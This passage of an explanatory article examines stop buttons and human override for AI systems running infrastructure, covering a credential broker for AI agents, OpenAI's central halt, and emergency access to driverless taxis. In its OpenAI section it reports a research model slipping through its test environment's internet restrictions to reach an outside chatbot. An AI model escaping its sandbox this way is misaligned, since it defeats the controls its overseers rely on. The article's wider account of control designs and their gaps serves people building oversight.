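Article 14 was due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new date for the listed uses, which include these utilities, as 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a European leasing industry federation. Until 2 December 2027, a water company that gives an AI system control of its pumps has no duty under Article 14 to provide a stop button.

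Article 14 doesn't specify how the stop must work. An on-screen button that the AI system manages might satisfy the wording, but a program with enough access could remove it. The emergency-stop standard for machinery is a better guide because it requires the stop to override every other function.

### A broker that holds the keys

One way to keep a program from locking people out is never to give it any credentials. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, describe a design that does this for AI agents managing cloud computers. The broker is a separate service that holds the powers the agents lack. Applied to a water plant, it would work like this:

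1. The agent proposes one exact change, such as raising tank 4's target level from 2.5 to 3 metres.
2. An admission service checks the proposal against the owner's rules. If it passes, the service signs a certificate that names the action, the equipment and the values, with an expiry time and a number that works only once.
3. The agent sends the certificate to the broker and asks it to make the change.
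4. The broker checks the signature and the expiry time, and compares the request with the certificate. It also checks that the rules haven't changed, that nobody has revoked the certificate or used it before, and that the equipment is still in roughly the state it was in at approval.
5. The broker checks that something in the system can actually enforce the certificate's limits. If the certificate allows 3 metres, there must be a way to block 4.
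6. If any check fails, the broker refuses and records why. If all of them pass, it creates a short-lived credential for that one change, makes the change and records the result.

The owner can cancel every unused certificate at once by raising a single counter. In He and Yu's tests, the cancellation took effect within 5.2 seconds. If the broker loses contact with the counter, it refuses all requests once its last reading is 5 seconds old.

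The prototype blocked all 1,000 attempts in each of nine kinds of attack or fault. The designers chose the attacks, so this is good evidence that the checks work but weaker evidence that no one can bypass them. The broker typically added 28 milliseconds to a change on one cloud platform and 137 on the other (the paper's conclusion gives 195 for the second). Even a 195-millisecond delay is negligible for a tank that takes 12 minutes to overflow.

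When the tolerance in the broker's check on the equipment's state was set to zero, it rejected every request if anything had changed in the background since approval. The level in a filling tank changes constantly, so at that setting the broker could refuse an agent's request to stop the pump because the level had risen since approval. A plant would have to set a tolerance that allows for normal changes, or exempt from the check any actions that only make things safer.

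### What the proof covers

He and Yu prove that an agent can't change anything without a valid, matching, unused certificate. If an agent without one tried to go around the broker, the equipment would refuse the change, because the equipment takes changes only from the broker and the agent has no credentials of its own. If the agent went through the broker, at least one check would fail and the change would be blocked.

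The proof depends mostly on its assumptions. It no longer applies if an engineer leaves an old administrator password in the agent's settings file. It also does not cover whether an approved change is sensible, so if the admission service approves a dangerous chlorine dose, the broker will carry it out.

The proof guarantees that agents are kept out, but not that a person can get in. In an emergency, an authorised operator signs a request with a personal key that no agent holds. The broker checks the signature and an emergency policy, makes the change, raises an alert and records it. The owner has to decide by ordinary procedure who holds the keys, how they prove who they are and who reviews each use.

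That gap matters most when the broker fails. He and Yu acknowledge that an outage blocks every agent. But the broker also checks emergency requests, so an outage could block the operator too. A similar circular dependency delayed Cloudflare's engineers. Operators of a plant that adopted this design would still want a hand switch wired to the pump.

### OpenAI's central halt

OpenAI built a way to stop its own models after a slow response to an incident in September 2026. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a research model had found a gap in its test environment's internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have been stopped. Someone shut it down by hand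 about two and a half hours later.

OpenAI's *Control Room*, announced in November, describes the replacement. Every research job that uses a model registers with a central service and gets an ID number. Before the model produces any output for a job, the software running the model checks with the service that the job may continue. When a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, the service marks the job's number as stopped and refuses the next check. The model's output ends within 35 seconds of the order. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that the delay occurs because the software reuses recent answers instead of checking with the service every time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published later that month, sets out the wider programme, which also includes sealed-off test environments and monitoring.

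OpenAI put the check for stop orders in the software that runs the model, which every job has to go through. It did not rely on the code for each job to enforce a stop order, because researchers write that code and change it often. A plant could likewise put the off switch for an AI program in the controller or the network, where the program can't edit it.

The 35 seconds don't include the time before somebody gives the order. In September, most of the two and a half hours went to deciding and to stopping the run by hand. A faster switch shortens the stopping but doesn't help a reviewer decide whether to press it.

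The halt also stops only the model. The rest of the job can keep running, as CIOL points out, so a script the model had already started might continue. OpenAI has published no figures on how often it uses the halt or how often the halt stops a job unnecessarily.

If the central service fails, all the research models stop. This is reasonable in a laboratory, where a halt loses only computing time. In a water plant run by an AI program, the same halt would leave the pumps uncontrolled unless the ordinary controller took over, so the plant would also need the fallback that the agencies recommend.

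### Driverless cars in the way

Emergency crews have faced this problem with driverless taxis. If one stops in front of a fire station, there is no driver to ask to move, and the person who needs to move it works for neither the owner nor the manufacturer.

Several companies run or test self-driving cars in California. Since 2018, the state has required manufacturers to give emergency services a plan that explains how to reach the company, tell whether a car is driving itself, switch off self-driving and get the car out of the road. A law that took effect on 1 July 2026 also requires a dedicated emergency telephone line and a voice link in the car to a remote human operator. Emergency officials can tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

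Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, trains emergency crews to contact the company, switch a car to manual driving and move it. Anyone trained can do this at the car, much like using the hand switch on a pump. But Amazon's Zoox builds taxis without a steering wheel or pedals, so a crew has to wait for the company or push or tow the car.

Remote help can fail when people need it most. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote employee a request to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. The same thing would happen in a plant where an AI program needed a person's approval for each unusual action, if a storm made every action unusual. It would help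 to limit how many requests one person must answer and to set a safe default for those that go unanswered.

The two-minute limit starts only when the company receives the message. A fire crew that takes a minute to find the number and another to explain the location could wait four minutes outside a burning house.

### When the person is the danger

All of this assumes that the person who takes over is right and means well, which some engineers doubt as a general rule. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, emergency cooling started automatically and the operators cut it back because they misread what was happening. The presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if they had left the cooling on. A flight computer that prevented any descent into terrain, whatever the pilot selected, would probably have saved Germanwings flight 9525.

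The problem may get worse as software improves. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may misread its output and act wrongly. They would then have less practice when overruling a better program. He and Yu also treat local operators and administrators as untrusted, because any of them might attempt a malicious emergency override.

Letting operators override a program can increase the number of mistakes and still reduce the total harm. Suppose a program makes 10,000 decisions and gets 10 wrong. Operators catch 8 of those mistakes but also overrule the program 50 times when it was right, so the plant now has 52 mistakes instead of 10. Suppose also that each of the program's mistakes floods a street, while each wrong override only stops a pump for ten minutes. If a flood counts as 100 times worse than a stopped pump, the harm falls from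 1,000 units to 250.

The best reply to the objection is to limit what the override can do. The operators at Three Mile Island could turn down a safety system. A mistaken or malicious person could do much less harm with a stop button, or with a switch that returns the pump to its ordinary controller. Putting the switch at the equipment also limits an attacker to one site at a time, whereas a fault in a program can appear at every site that runs it.

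On the Boeing 737 MAX, flight software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down when the sensor gave false readings, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The pilots had switches that cut off the motor the software used to move the tail. According to Ethiopian investigators, the crew of the second aircraft used them but then could not move the tail with the backup hand wheel. The switches worked as designed, but the wheel was too hard to turn at that speed.
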